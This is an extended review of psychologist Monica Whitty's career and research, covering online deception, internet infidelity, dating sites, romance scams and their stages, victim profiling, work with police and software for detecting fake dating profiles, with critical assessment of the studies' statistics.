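# Monica Whitty: career and research in cyberpsychology and online fraud

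## Training in Sydney, early posts and books on online relationships

Monica Whitty is a psychologist, trained in Australia, who studies how people behave and present themselves online, and how others deceive them there. She is best known for her research on online romance scams. She is now Professor of Human Factors in Cyber Security at Monash University in Melbourne and heads its Department of Software Systems and Cybersecurity. "Human factors" here means the ways people's behaviour and decisions affect the safety of computer systems and their users.

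Her field is cyberpsychology, the study of how people think, feel and behave when they use digital technology. The British Psychological Society's *Cyberpsychology Section* focuses on the internet but also covers virtual reality and artificial intelligence. In an online romance scam, a criminal uses a false identity to build a romantic relationship with someone and then takes that person's money. This is a type of mass-marketing fraud, which Whitty and Young define in *Cyberpsychology* (2017) as fraud that exploits mass communication, such as bulk mail, email or social networking sites, to con people out of money. They add that the harm can be psychological as well as financial.

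Before she studied fraud, Whitty wrote mostly about flirting, dating, cheating and lying for roughly her first decade as an internet researcher, usually among people with no criminal purpose.

### From Macquarie to Nottingham Trent

Whitty took both her psychology degrees at Macquarie University in Sydney. Monash dates the BA with honours to 1992 and the PhD to 2000. According to the University of Southampton, she worked in Macquarie's School of Psychology in 1995 and 1996 and at the University of Western Sydney from 1998 to 2003.

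Her university profiles and publication lists do not include the title of her thesis, but it was probably about how young men and women imagine their futures. Nearly all her talks from the first two years of Nottingham Trent University's list of her work, which goes back to 1997, are on that subject. For *The myth of the superwoman* (2001), Whitty collected stories about their future lives from 280 people, half aged 17 to 22 and half aged 28 to 33. The younger group had grander dreams. Some of the young women, the "superwomen" of the title, foresaw a perfect partner, children and a very successful career, with little time left for leisure. In *Possible Selves* (2002), she compared story-writing with interviews and questionnaires and found that the stories were best at bringing out people's ideal selves.

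"Possible selves" is a term from the psychologists Hazel Markus and Paula Nurius for the people you expect, hope or fear you will become. Whitty used both the idea and the story-writing method again in her internet research.

She moved to Britain in 2003 as a lecturer at Queen's University Belfast, then to Nottingham Trent University, probably in 2007 or 2008. The publisher of Whitty, Baker and Inman's *Online Matchmaking* (2007) lists her at Queen's, while Routledge's author note for Whitty and Joinson's *Truth, Lies and Trust on the Internet* (2009), which went on sale in August 2008, lists her as a senior lecturer at Nottingham Trent. Author notes can be out of date, so the date of the move is uncertain. She was still at Nottingham Trent on 12 November 2010, when she gave a talk in Cambridge. According to Southampton, she became a reader at Nottingham Trent, the British grade just below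 professor, before leaving for a chair at Leicester.

### Lying in chat rooms

When Whitty began this work, researchers disagreed about whether people could form close relationships online. Some thought that without faces, voices and gestures, online contact was bound to be impersonal or hostile. Others thought anonymity helped people say more about themselves. In a 2001 paper, Whitty and Jeff Gavin found some support for the second view. Men told them that "white lies" protected their anonymity and so let them be more open about intimate matters. Women were more likely to lie or withhold details, such as where they lived, to stay safe.

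In *Liar, liar!* (2002), Whitty tested these ideas on a larger group. She asked each of 180 first-year students at Western Sydney to give a paper questionnaire to one man and one woman who used chat rooms. The students returned 320, half from men and half from women, and the respondents' average age was 21. Respondents rated, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), how often they lied, how open they were and how much emotional support they gave and received.

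About 63% said they received at least some emotional support in chat rooms. Men lied more than women overall (3.09 against 2.81 on average), and they lied more about their gender, occupation, education and income. Men who exaggerate their income in chat rooms behave much as men do in lonely-hearts advertisements. Women lied more than men for safety reasons (2.79 against 2.38). Whitty concluded that people often carry traditional gender roles onto the internet, although some theorists had hoped it would help people escape them.

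These differences are statistically significant but small. The gap between men and women in overall lying is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. The sample was also young, Australian and 87% single, and Whitty had to rely on participants to report their own lying truthfully.

Time spent online made a bigger difference. People who used chat rooms for 11 hours a week or more received more support (2.86 against 1.82), were more open and lied less than those who used them for two hours or less. Whitty took this as evidence that trust grows gradually online, as it does face to face. She may well be right, but a single survey can't establish this, because people who found friendly company may have stayed while the others left. The heavy-use group also had fewer than 40 people.

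### What counts as cheating

In her next large study, Whitty asked whether something done entirely online can be a betrayal. The question mattered for therapy, because a therapist who saw cybersex as no real threat might dismiss a client's distress over a partner's cybersex as an overreaction.

For *Pushing the Wrong Buttons* (2003), Whitty surveyed 1,117 people aged 17 to 70. Of these, 353 Australians completed the survey on paper and the rest completed it online, many of them from the Americas. They rated acts on a scale from "not considered as infidelity" to "extreme infidelity". Some acts were offline, such as going to a strip club or having sex with someone else, and others were online, such as cybersex with a stranger, either once or regularly with the same person. The list also included sharing deep emotional information, online and offline.

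Whitty then ran a factor analysis, which finds items that people tend to answer alike. The answers fell into three groups, which she labelled sexual infidelity, emotional infidelity and pornography. The grouping depended more on what people did than on whether they did it online. The online items did not cluster together, as they should have if people thought of online cheating as a separate kind of behaviour.

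Younger people were generally more likely than older people to rate sexual acts as betrayal. Whitty had predicted the opposite, on the assumption that the young have more liberal attitudes to sex. The effect of age also depended on gender and relationship status.

This study is stronger than the chat-room survey because it is bigger and reaches well beyond students, who had dominated earlier research on infidelity. Still, most participants volunteered over the internet, and all of them used it for at least an hour a week. Whitty dropped the eight gay and bisexual respondents from the sample because there were so few. Participants also rated acts on a list, which is different from finding out that a partner has done one of them.

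Whitty took a different approach to the same question in *The 'Realness' of Cyber-cheating* (2005), using a method similar to the one in her work on young people's futures. She gave 234 people the opening of a story about internet infidelity and asked them to write the rest. Most treated the affair as a real betrayal. This method can't show how common a view is in the population, but it lets people raise things a researcher might not have thought to list.

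### Dating sites and the first two books

Whitty wrote her first book with Adrian Carr, a specialist in psychodynamic theory at Western Sydney. They had already set out its central idea in *Cyberspace as potential space* (2003), a paper on flirting online. The idea comes from the British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who thought that children learn to manage the border between their inner world and the outside one through play, often with the help of a treasured object such as a blanket or a teddy bear. He called the area where this happens "potential space". Whitty and Carr proposed that the internet can work similarly for adults, giving them a relatively safe place to try out flirting and romance.

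*Cyberspace Romance* (2006) extends that idea to a range of online relationships, including unhealthy ones. When Whitty announced the book to a mailing list of internet researchers, she passed on the publisher's warning that trouble comes when people "venture too far into the realms of fantasy". To explain online affairs, she and Carr used another psychoanalyst's idea, Melanie Klein's concept of splitting. Garcia (2007), in a review of the book, describes their argument that people sometimes separate what they do online from the rest of their lives. This plausibly explains how someone might carry on an affair without feeling unfaithful, but it is hard to test, and Whitty and Carr said that their 2003 paper was not an empirical study.

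The book's chapter on dating sites draws on Whitty's research on an Australian site and returns to the idea of "possible selves". People in chat rooms could try out a self with no intention of meeting anyone, but people on dating sites usually hoped to meet, so to succeed they had to "live up to" their profiles in person, as Whitty put it. In a 2006 talk she said daters had to balance an "attractive" self with an "actual" self, and she later called this account the BAR approach. Whitty and Young's textbook describes people on these sites as turning themselves into something like a commodity, and says some lie about details such as height and weight.

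I'd be wary of treating this as a finding about online daters in general, since it rests on one site in one country.

According to The Conversation, funders of projects Whitty has led include the dating companies match.com and RSVP, as well as public bodies such as the British Academy.

Her second book, *Online Matchmaking*, is a collection she edited with Andrea Baker of Ohio University and James Inman of the University of Tennessee. The contributors come from fields as different as journalism, health and sociology. The chapters roughly follow the order of a courtship, from presenting oneself to meeting face to face, and then turn to the darker sides of online dating. Monash credits Whitty with five books, including this one.

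### Truth and lies with Adam Joinson

Adam Joinson, then a senior lecturer in information systems at the University of Bath, had studied why people reveal so much about themselves online, and Whitty had studied how they misrepresent themselves. Their book, *Truth, Lies and Trust on the Internet*, argued that the internet encourages both. Someone who feels anonymous may confide in a stranger, but may also find it easier to lie.

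Hannabuss (2010), reviewing *Truth, Lies and Trust on the Internet*, considered it a useful introduction for students but found that much of it repackaged the pair's earlier work and that it was nearly impossible to tell what their own views were. The book includes a chapter on fraud, spam and cons, which Whitty later studied in earnest at Leicester.

The two also worked with Tom Buchanan and Alex Meredith on whether people lie more online. Whitty, Buchanan and colleagues (2012), in *Not All Lies Are Spontaneous*, asked people to keep an online diary of their lies across different media. This was a better way of counting lies than asking people how often they lie in general, as Whitty had done ten years earlier. Of the 104 people who took part, 76 completed the diaries. They were most likely to lie on the telephone.

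That result fits the feature-based model, a theory that people lie most when a conversation happens in real time, leaves no record and keeps the speakers apart, as a phone call does. Whitty and Young acknowledge in their textbook that the fit is weaker when researchers separate planned lies from spontaneous ones. The study had only 76 complete diaries, so it isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the popular belief that people lie most online.

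### Taboos and virtual lives with Garry Young

Garry Young was a senior lecturer in psychology at Nottingham Trent with a strong interest in philosophy. He and Whitty began with a puzzle about video games. Many players will happily murder a character but would be appalled by a game that let them rape one, even though the usual defence, that it is only pixels, applies equally to both acts.

In several papers from 2010 onwards, and then in *Transcending Taboos* (2012), Young and Whitty asked why people draw these distinctions and what breaking a taboo in a game does to the player, rather than whether such acts are right or wrong. They thought psychology was a better guide than morality to what games should permit. Their main concern was whether players can cope with moving between a space where an act is allowed and a world where it is forbidden, since some people may cope badly. In her Cambridge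 talk, *Morals and taboos in cyberspace* (2010), Whitty made the related point that a single rule for all online spaces is unlikely to work because people's expectations differ from one space to another.

The approach is attractive because it turns a moral stalemate into a question researchers can study. But it needs evidence about which players are vulnerable, and there was little. In the textbook, Whitty and Young judge the evidence linking violent games to aggression weak at best, and say only that the available research suggests some people might struggle with taboo content. A reader could also object that a game might be wrong even if it harmed none of its players.

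Their textbook, *Cyberpsychology*, is Whitty's fifth book. Wiley released it in December 2016, though it is dated 2017. Whitty and Young argue that the internet has changed how people understand the self, and that theories of the online self need to distinguish places where users can see one another from places where they can't. The book's topics range from online education to cyberwarfare, and one chapter covers mass-marketing fraud, phishing and illegal downloads. Wiley calls it the first textbook in the field, but that claim is doubtful because the British Psychological Society's reading list, which recommends the book, also includes a *Cyberpsychology* by Alison Attrill from 2015.

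Whitty and Young still write together. In a paper published in *Philosophy and Technology* in June 2026, they argue that a life in virtual reality could be as meaningful as one outside it, and in some cases more so.

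## Leicester: the first large studies of online romance scams

Whitty joined the University of Leicester in December 2010 as Professor of Contemporary Media. There she moved from studying people who slightly misrepresent themselves on dating profiles to studying criminals who invent entire identities. Her main collaborator was Tom Buchanan, a psychologist at the University of Westminster who studies how people present themselves online. They had already worked together on the diary research on lying and on a 2009 paper about online daters and speed daters.

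Academics had written very little about the online romance scam, which appeared in about 2008. *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) traces it to an older postal fraud, in which men answered personal ads in adult magazines and sent money to a criminal posing as the woman in the photographs.

The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the UK's public funder of social science, supported the work with two grants. The first, of £79,552.51, ran from December 2010 to November 2011 and paid for surveys of victims, interviews with them and an analysis of their posts online. The second, of £77,544.81, paid for turning the findings into training packages for the police. Both grants appear in *Confronting online dating scams*, an impact case study, which is the University of Leicester's own account, written for the UK's national research assessment, of what its research changed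 outside academia. Leicester gives December 2011 as the start of the follow-on project, while *Internet Fraud*, the University of Westminster's case study on the same research, gives February 2012.

### Thirteen people and 230,000 victims

Nobody knew how common the scam was. Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, had identified 592 victims in the year to April 2011 but believed there were many more. Whitty and Buchanan therefore worked with the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), then Britain's national agency against organised crime, on a survey that the University of Leicester funded and the polling company YouGov carried out.

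*The Online Romance Scam* (Whitty and Buchanan, 2012) reports the results of a YouGov survey of 2,028 adults in Great Britain, conducted online between 6 and 8 July 2011. YouGov described the scam and then asked, "Have you or anyone you know ever been a victim", where a victim was someone who had lost any amount of money. Of those surveyed, 0.65% said they had lost money themselves. Whitty and Buchanan don't give a count, but 0.65% of 2,028 is about 13 people.

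To get from there to a national figure, they multiplied the number of British adults by the share who had lost money, and then by the share of adults who were online:

47,754,569 × 0.0065 × 0.74 ≈ 230,000

Each of the 13 therefore represents nearly 18,000 victims. With so few people, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 120,000 to 390,000 victims, by a standard calculation. If three of the 13 misread the question, the estimate would be more than 50,000 too high. The figure may also be too low, because some victims may have been too embarrassed to say yes, and those who hadn't yet realised that their partner was a criminal couldn't have.

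The estimate is almost 390 times Action Fraud's figure, but Action Fraud counted victims identified in one year, while YouGov asked whether people had ever lost money. If the 230,000 fell victim over the roughly three years since the scam appeared, that is about 77,000 a year, or 130 times the recorded number. Many may also have lost too little to bother reporting it. Of Action Fraud's 592 victims, 203 had lost more than £5,000.

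Even the bottom of the range is far above 592, so Whitty and Buchanan were surely right that most victims did not report the crime. More recent figures also suggest this. According to AlphaGalileo's *It's grooming, not gullibility*, the UK had over 8,000 reports of romance fraud in 2024, and victims report only 13% of fraud cases. If that rate holds for romance scams, there were about 60,000 cases that year. But the exact figure of 230,000 is not reliable. The 2012 paper says there "may have been" about that many victims, which is fair, but by 2015 Whitty and Buchanan were writing "at least 230,000", which the survey can't support.

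The survey also found that 52% of adults had heard of the scam, most often through television or newspapers.

### The seven stages

To learn how the criminals work, Whitty interviewed 14 women and six men aged 38 to 71. Sixteen had lost money, from £300 to £240,000. The other four had lost no money but still felt they were victims. She found some through SOCA, and others volunteered after taking part in a survey of victims. Most interviews lasted three to five hours. *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013) used these accounts to divide the scam into seven stages.

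The first stage is the search for an ideal partner. All 20 people had hoped to meet one. Some had been single for years, while others had just left a relationship. The same is true of most people on dating sites, so this stage does little to explain who becomes a victim.

**Stage 2: the ideal profile.** The criminal posts a profile with stolen photographs. Profiles aimed at heterosexual women usually showed a successful man, such as an army general or a businessman, often a widower with a child. Those aimed at heterosexual men showed an attractive and often much younger woman who was a student or had a low-paid job such as nursing. The men in profiles aimed at gay men ranged from designers to poor students.

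Whitty called the third stage grooming, a term she borrowed from research on child abuse, where it means winning a child's trust in order to exploit the child. The criminal declares love early, moves the conversation off the dating site and writes every day, often morning and evening, for weeks or months. The criminal claims to work abroad to explain why the couple can't meet. Genuine online daters, by contrast, usually try to meet within weeks, as Whitty knew from her earlier research.

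She argues that the technology helps the criminal at this stage. The communication researcher Joseph Walther uses the term "hyperpersonal" for online relationships that become more intimate than they would face to face. The sender can choose what to reveal, and the receiver idealises the sender. Victims also had a lasting record of the messages, which they said they reread constantly. Towards the end of the stage, the criminal may ask for a small gift as a test.

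In the fourth stage, the sting, most of the criminals began with a small request and then asked for more, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. Others went straight to a crisis, such as a car accident, which left the victim no time to check the story. One woman had told her supposed fiancé how much she had saved for a life in France. After about a month of grooming, she sent more than £90,000 in a weekend. If a victim refuses to pay, the criminal may go back to grooming and try again later.

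In the fifth stage, continuation, the scammer presents new crises or makes a long series of small requests. A victim who turns down a large request may get a smaller one, a method known as door-in-the-face. One man couldn't afford £2,000 for an airfare, so the "woman" told him she could find half of it herself, and he paid the rest. Scammers often add doctors, lawyers and diplomats to the story to make it more convincing. Three of the women travelled to Ghana to sign for money they believed they would receive, and armed men held them there for days.

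The sixth stage was sexual abuse. In a few cases, when the money had run out, the criminal persuaded the victim to perform sexual acts in front of a webcam.

In the seventh stage, re-victimisation, the scam often continued after victims learned the truth. Some heard from a person posing as a police officer in West Africa, who offered to return their money for a fee. Others heard from the criminal, who confessed to the fraud but claimed to have fallen in love with them. One man had fallen for romance scams more than 40 times.

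### Why victims keep paying

Earlier researchers had argued that people fall for scams because of errors of judgement, such as trusting anyone in authority or rushing because an offer is about to expire. Whitty found the same errors among her interviewees and added an idea from research on gambling. A near win, such as three lemons and an orange on a slot machine, can keep a gambler playing. Similarly, a victim who buys a plane ticket for a partner, then hears that the partner had an accident on the way to the airport, may feel that they nearly met.

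Whitty's interviewees often checked what they were told. They asked for boarding passes and looked at official letters, which the criminals forged. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, and the criminal promptly added a Nigerian ambassador to the story. Whitty rejected a popular theory that victims respond to emotion and ignore the facts. She thinks a better explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs, which people can reduce by explaining one of them away. If she is right, telling people to check the facts is not enough. In *Anatomy*, she suggests that daters should insist on meeting within a month and move on if the other person makes excuses.

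The order of the main stages is fairly well supported. For *Anatomy*, Whitty combined the interviews with 200 posts from a victims' support site and a two-hour interview with a SOCA officer who had worked on these cases for four years. She arrived at a simpler five-stage sequence with the same core of profile, grooming and sting.

Other parts of the model have weaker support. Whitty says that grooming determined whether a victim went on to pay, but only four of her interviewees had not paid. In a later paper on the same interviews, she and Buchanan say that these four didn't pay at first because they couldn't find the money. On stage 6, the 2013 paper says that some criminals used the webcam recordings for blackmail, but *Anatomy* says that none of the participants reported any blackmail. Whitty also relied on victims' memories of events that were sometimes years old, and she had no comparison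 group of people who had spotted the fraud at once.

The review *What do we know about online romance fraud studies*, which covers research from 2000 to 2021, cites Whitty for the point that romance fraud differs from other online fraud because the criminal deliberately tries to create an emotional connection or dependence. Researchers continue to build stage models. Asyalı and colleagues (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, propose one for "pig butchering", in which criminals build trust before drawing the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

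### Grief for someone who never existed

Whitty and Buchanan call the harm a "double hit", because victims lose a relationship as well as their money. *The Online dating romance scam* (Whitty and Buchanan, 2015) examined this in the same 20 interviews. Most interviewees said that losing the relationship upset them more than losing the money, and many compared it to a death. Two said they would pay to keep the relationship going even though they knew it was false. The police had already told one of them, a heterosexual man, that he was writing to a man.

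Victims had often told the criminal things they had never told anyone else, and some described the experience as therapeutic. After learning of the scam, they struggled to connect the messages with a stranger rather than the person in the photographs. One woman tracked down the man in the photographs and sent him unwelcome romantic emails.

Participants also had little help with their grief. Families were often angry about the money, and one woman's children stopped speaking to her over their lost inheritance. Most participants felt depressed and a few had considered suicide. Some appeared to have post-traumatic stress, particularly the women held in Ghana, although nobody made a clinical diagnosis.

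The four people who had lost no money reported much the same distress. Four is a tiny number, but a larger study supports the finding. For *The online dating romance scam* (2013), Buchanan and Whitty surveyed dating-site users and members of a victims' support site. According to Westminster, they found considerable distress among people who had fallen for a scam but lost no money. This is good evidence that the harm is not only financial, so a count of stolen money will miss some of it.

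Whitty made a stronger claim in 2012, when she presented early results at a British Psychological Society conference. Medical Xpress' *Victims of online dating scams feel doubly traumatized* (2012) quotes her as saying that the trauma of this scam "is worse than any other". She may be right, but she had not interviewed victims of other scams for comparison. The 2015 paper is more cautious and warns against generalising from 20 people, some of whom came to the study through SOCA.

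### Working with the police

In the interviews, victims whom officers had approached after an investigation generally described them as kind, while those who had gone to the police themselves mostly met with dismissal. Some victims responded to kindness by falling in love with the officer on their case. Whitty and Buchanan call this transference, a psychoanalytic term for redirecting feelings from one person to another. They advised officers to be sympathetic but to set boundaries and refer victims to counselling early. They also wanted courts to give romance scam victims the protections available to intimidated witnesses, such as screens or a video link.

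In 2012 and 2013, Whitty presented her findings to officers on the City of London Police's three-week fraud course, which takes 30 to 50 officers at a time. After advice from Buchanan, the National Policing Improvement Agency added how to treat romance scam victims to what it expected first responders to learn. The researchers could also correct a police assumption that the typical victim was an older heterosexual woman.

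Whitty helped with prosecutions as well. In Operation Podium, a Metropolitan Police case with 62 identified victims, she advised officers on how to debrief the victims. Three of them had developed feelings for male officers without the police recognising it, so the force assigned a female liaison officer. The defendant eventually pleaded guilty, and Leicester says a report by Whitty informed the sentence. She also helped SOCA prepare victims for a trial in Ghana, where prosecutors used the research to answer a defence claim that the victims were mentally unstable.

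The most ambitious project was an attempt to stop people paying. SOCA and Devon and Cornwall Police identified likely victims, wrote to them and held a meeting to offer support. The two universities describe it very differently:

| | Leicester | Westminster |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 50 | 200 |
| Invited to the meeting | Everyone who got a letter | People losing large amounts, with family and other associates |
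| Result | Five victims attended, and all but one kept sending money | Feedback "suggested" the letters prevented further small losses |

Both accounts may be true. Leicester could be describing one batch of letters, and a letter might put off someone who has sent £50 but not someone who has sent £50,000. Leicester's wording could also be a slip, as a failure would be odd in a document written to show success. But the wording matches what Whitty had found in her interviews, where most victims who learned the truth from the police went back to the same scam or fell for another.

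Neither account can show whether the letters worked. Five people are too few to judge a meeting by, and those who came may have been unusually attached to the relationship or worried about it. Westminster doesn't say who gave the feedback or how many did. Some people would have stopped paying anyway, because they ran out of money or became suspicious. SOCA could have tested the letters by writing to a random half of the likely victims first and comparing how much money each half went on to send.

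In its case study, Leicester says that public awareness of the scam rose significantly after media coverage of the research, citing an increase from 48% to 52% for television and from 11% to 15% for radio. Westminster explains in its own case study that these are shares of the people who already knew about the scam. The percentages therefore show where those people had heard of it, and the total number who knew about it may not have changed.

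### SuperIdentity

Whitty was also the cyberpsychologist on SuperIdentity, a project to link people's physical and online identities. It ran from October 2011 to March 2015, according to the University of Bath's *SID An Exploration of Super Identity*, and involved six British universities and a US national laboratory. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council provided £1.9 million, and the US Department of Homeland Security also contributed. The team looked for connections between clues to identity, such as whether the way someone swipes a phone screen can help predict their age or gender.

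Whitty's part returned to the idea of "possible selves" from her early research. In an interview on the University of Southampton's website, she said that people whose everyday self fell far short of their ideal self were more likely to be depressed and anxious. She said that a gap between their everyday self and the self they showed on Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter or a dating site was not linked to depression or anxiety.

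## Warwick: who falls for scams and whether software can spot them

Whitty moved to the University of Warwick, probably in 2016. A paper published in September 2015 still gives her address as Leicester, while her 2017 New Statesman article *Hacking the heart* introduces her as a cyberpsychologist at Warwick. She worked in the Cyber Security Centre at WMG, the university's engineering and manufacturing department. Her colleagues there and at other universities could build software to detect fraud, and she could tell them how scammers win trust and why victims ignore warnings.

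She also studied insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will harm it. This work began at Leicester with Corporate Insider Threat Detection, a joint project with the University of Oxford and Cardiff University. The UK's National Cyber Security Programme and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, funded it. The team used real cases to work out how an employee's motives and behaviour, along with signs on the computer network, might give warning of an attack.

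### Two pictures of the victim

At Leicester, Whitty and Buchanan had hoped to identify the types of people most at risk from romance scams. Some dating sites already gave their members personality tests, so those sites could have used the results to warn vulnerable members. For their 2013 study, Whitty and Buchanan emailed more than 250,000 members of a dating company's UK sites, and 853 completed the questionnaire. Another 397 people, mostly Americans, came from an online support group for victims.

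Participants filled in standard scales for loneliness, personality, sensation seeking and romantic beliefs. Whitty and Buchanan predicted that victims would be lonelier, more extraverted, more agreeable, less neurotic, keener on thrills and more romantic. The results supported only the prediction about romantic beliefs, in both groups. Idealisation, the expectation that a true love will be nearly perfect, mattered most among these beliefs.

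They judged the effect too small to be much use in preventing crime. In the support group, each extra point on the idealisation scale multiplied the odds of having been fooled by 1.25. They equate this to a Cohen's d of 0.12, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation between victims and non-victims. But that is the effect of a single point, and the scale's standard deviation is about four points. Victims' average scores were about half a standard deviation above those of non-victims among the dating-site members (11.8 against 10.0), and about three-quarters of a standard deviation above them in the support group.

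So the link with idealisation is stronger than the paper suggests. It still can't be used to identify individual victims, because the two groups overlap heavily. The support-group result also depends on only 42 people who had not been fooled, and non-victims who join such a group may be unusually wary of online romance.

The study also provided the evidence against the police assumption about older heterosexual women. Among the dating-site members, 16% of heterosexual men said a scammer had fooled them, compared with 14% of heterosexual women and 24% of gay men. Victims were on average less than two years older than non-victims. Only a minority of the victims, 20 people, had lost money.

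Whitty later described victims differently, writing in *Do You Love Me?* (2018) that those who fall for romance scams tend to be middle-aged, well-educated women. She had surveyed 11,780 British adults from a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics, and compared the 200 who had fallen for a romance scam with 10,723 who had never fallen for any mass-marketing fraud.

The questionnaire covered impulsivity, addictive tendencies, kindness, greed, trust and how much control people feel they have over their lives. Victims were more impulsive in two ways: they sought more excitement and scored higher on "urgency", a tendency to act rashly under strong emotion. They also scored higher on addictive tendencies and lower on kindness. The paper's abstract describes them as more "trustworthy", but the results show no significant difference on that measure. Victims were more trusting of other people,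 so the abstract should probably read "trusting".

The claim about women is misleading. Women made up 60% of the victims but 63% of the whole panel, according to Whitty's *Predicting susceptibility to cyber-fraud victimhood* (2019), which uses the same survey. About 1.6% of the women and 1.8% of the men were therefore victims, nearly as even a split as in 2013. Gender may still have had an effect once Whitty's statistical model allowed for other traits. Sorell and Whitty say in *Online romance scams and victimhood* (2019) that men were originally as likely as women to be victims but that most victims are now women. That may be true of cases reported to the authorities, but this survey doesn't show it.

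The finding on age looks more solid. People aged 35 to 54 made up 63% of the victims. The panel's average age was 48.5, with a standard deviation of 16.3, so if its ages followed a bell curve, only about 45% of its members would have been in that range.

But the two studies compared victims with different groups. The non-victims in 2013 were mostly other online daters, while those in 2018 were a cross-section of the public, including people who had never used a dating site. Whitty suggests that middle-aged and well-educated people may simply be more likely to date online. About 65% of the 2013 dating-site sample had a degree, against 39% of the 2018 panel, although that dating company targeted professionals. The 2018 study is therefore a better guide to who in the population becomes a victim, and the 2013 study to which online daters do.

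The 2018 model also appears to predict victimhood far better. Its R², a measure of how well the traits together account for who was a victim, was 0.354. The figures for the two groups in 2013 were 0.03 and 0.07, or roughly 0.05 and 0.14 when converted to the version of R² used in 2018. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from adding age and education to the model, and from including people who don't date online.

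The result on kindness is the hardest to interpret. Whitty suggests that less kind people may have fewer friends to check a profile for them, or that the scam may have cut victims off from others. Careless answers could also explain the result. Whitty removed people who failed attention checks, but the sample included only 200 victims, so a few dozen people ticking boxes at random could have shifted the results.

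The same survey suggests that no single victim profile fits every type of fraud. Victims of online fraud in general tended to be older, and repeat victims differed little from one-time victims. Whitty returned to victim profiling in a 2025 review.

### Looking for the scammer instead

If personality tests can't identify future victims, the alternative is to detect the criminals. The project Detecting and Preventing Mass-Marketing Fraud aimed to do this with about £0.84 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which also supported the 2018 survey. Whitty led the project until Tom Sorell, a philosopher at Warwick, took over in its final stages. The computer scientists included Awais Rashid, Matthew Edwards and Claudia Peersman, then at Lancaster, and Gianluca Stringhini at University College London. Angela Sasse, also at University College London, was an expert on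 how people respond to security measures, and Michael Levi of Cardiff was an expert on fraud.

People are not very good at spotting fake profiles. For *Who can spot an online romance scam?* (2019), Whitty showed 261 British adults 20 dating profiles, half of them fake. They judged 13.5 correctly on average, compared with the 10 expected from guessing. They missed about a third of the fakes and wrongly suspected about a third of the genuine profiles. People who took longer did better, and so did impulsive people, which Whitty had not expected.

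*Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud* (Suarez-Tangil, Edwards and colleagues, 2019) describes the project's attempt to do better with software. Whitty, who had moved to Melbourne by then, was one of its six authors. Ordinary spam filters look for unsolicited messages or the same text sent to many people. On a dating site, everyone writes to strangers, and the team assumed that scammers write to each victim by hand. They therefore focused on the profile, which a site can check before the scammer contacts anyone.

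The researchers used data from datingnmore.com, a small dating site that screens its members and publishes the scam profiles it finds. In March 2017, they collected 14,720 ordinary profiles, about a third of the site's total, and 5,402 scam profiles. Only about 3,500 of the scam profiles were originals, and the rest were variants of them.

The fake profiles matched much of what Whitty had heard from victims. The fake men averaged about 50 years old and the fake women about 30, while real members of both sexes averaged about 40. Half of the fake men claimed to be engineers or in the military. Scammers also wrote longer descriptions than real members did and used more emotional language.

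### How the software works

The system has three classifiers, each of which estimates the probability that a profile is fake.

The demographics classifier uses age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, marital status and location. If a profile includes all of these, the classifier uses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. If some are missing, it switches to naive Bayes, which treats each detail as a separate clue and can work without the missing ones.

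For images, a neural network writes a caption for each photograph, such as "a man riding on the back of a brown horse". A second program, a support vector machine, then uses the words in the captions to separate real profiles from fake ones. Words such as "military" and "group" point towards a scam, while "pizza" and "child" point towards a real person.

The text classifier, another support vector machine, uses pairs of neighbouring words in the description. Its strongest clues to a scam include affectionate phrases such as "caring and", and slightly odd English, such as starting a description with "Im" or "Am".

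The team trained these three classifiers on 60% of the profiles. They then ran the classifiers on another 20% and used the results to train a final program to weight each one. They tested the whole system on the remaining 20%. Variants of the same scam profile were kept in the same portion so that the software couldn't score well by recognising near-copies.

| Method | Scam profiles caught, of 1,099 | Real profiles wrongly flagged, of 2,874 |
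|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 903 | 149 |
| Images | 600 | 2 |
| Text | 884 | 116 |
| Simple majority vote | 910 | 4 |
| Weighted combination | 1,021 | 40 |

The weighted combination classified 97% of the profiles correctly. It did much better than the people in Whitty's experiment, who saw profiles taken from the same dating site and its list of scams.

### What happens when few profiles are fake

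More than a quarter of the profiles in the test were fake, which is probably far more than on most dating sites. Suppose that a site has 100,000 profiles and 1% of them are fake. If the software made errors at the same rates as in the test, the results would be:

Fake profiles caught: 1,000 × 1,021 ÷ 1,099 ≈ 929

Real profiles flagged: 99,000 × 40 ÷ 2,874 ≈ 1,378

Share of flags that are wrong: 1,378 ÷ (929 + 1,378) ≈ 60%

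So most of the people flagged would be innocent, compared with only 4% in the test. The software would still be over 98% accurate, but a program that labelled every profile genuine would be 99% accurate.

The simple majority vote would suit such a site better. It would catch about 828 of the 1,000 fakes and wrongly flag about 138 real members, so only one flag in seven would be wrong. This estimate is rough because it is based on just four errors in the test. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues recognise the trade-off and say dating sites should have staff review the alerts. Someone running the software on their own computer might accept more false alarms, since missing one possible date does less harm than falling for a scam.

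The software may also do worse on other sites, and the team had not tested it on any. Datingnmore.com has many members in Latin America and Spain, while nearly three-quarters of the scam profiles that gave a location claimed to be in the US. Latitude was the second most useful clue in the demographics classifier, but it would help much less on a site where nearly everyone is American. The team also relied on the site's moderators to identify fake profiles, so any scammer who had fooled them counted as a real member.

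### Warnings and blame

The team had considered the harm false alarms could do before building the classifier. *Ethical and Social Challenges with developing Automated Methods to Detect and Warn* (Whitty, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan for a browser extension that would read a user's messages and warn them if they seemed to be talking to a scammer. In the paper's imagined example, an American general meets someone well suited to him online. The other person is socially awkward, exaggerates a little and flatters too much, so the software warns the general, who ends the relationship. Both may have lost a rare chance of happiness, and the other person never knew that a program had analysed their messages.

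Whitty and colleagues suggest putting suspicious contacts in a kind of junk folder, showing a probability, or giving the user steps for checking the person's identity. The last seems the most promising, because it helps users find out more and leaves the decision to them. But Whitty's interviews showed that scammers are good at forging evidence and that victims often believe them over the police. The team would have had to test whether people trusted a browser extension more than the police.

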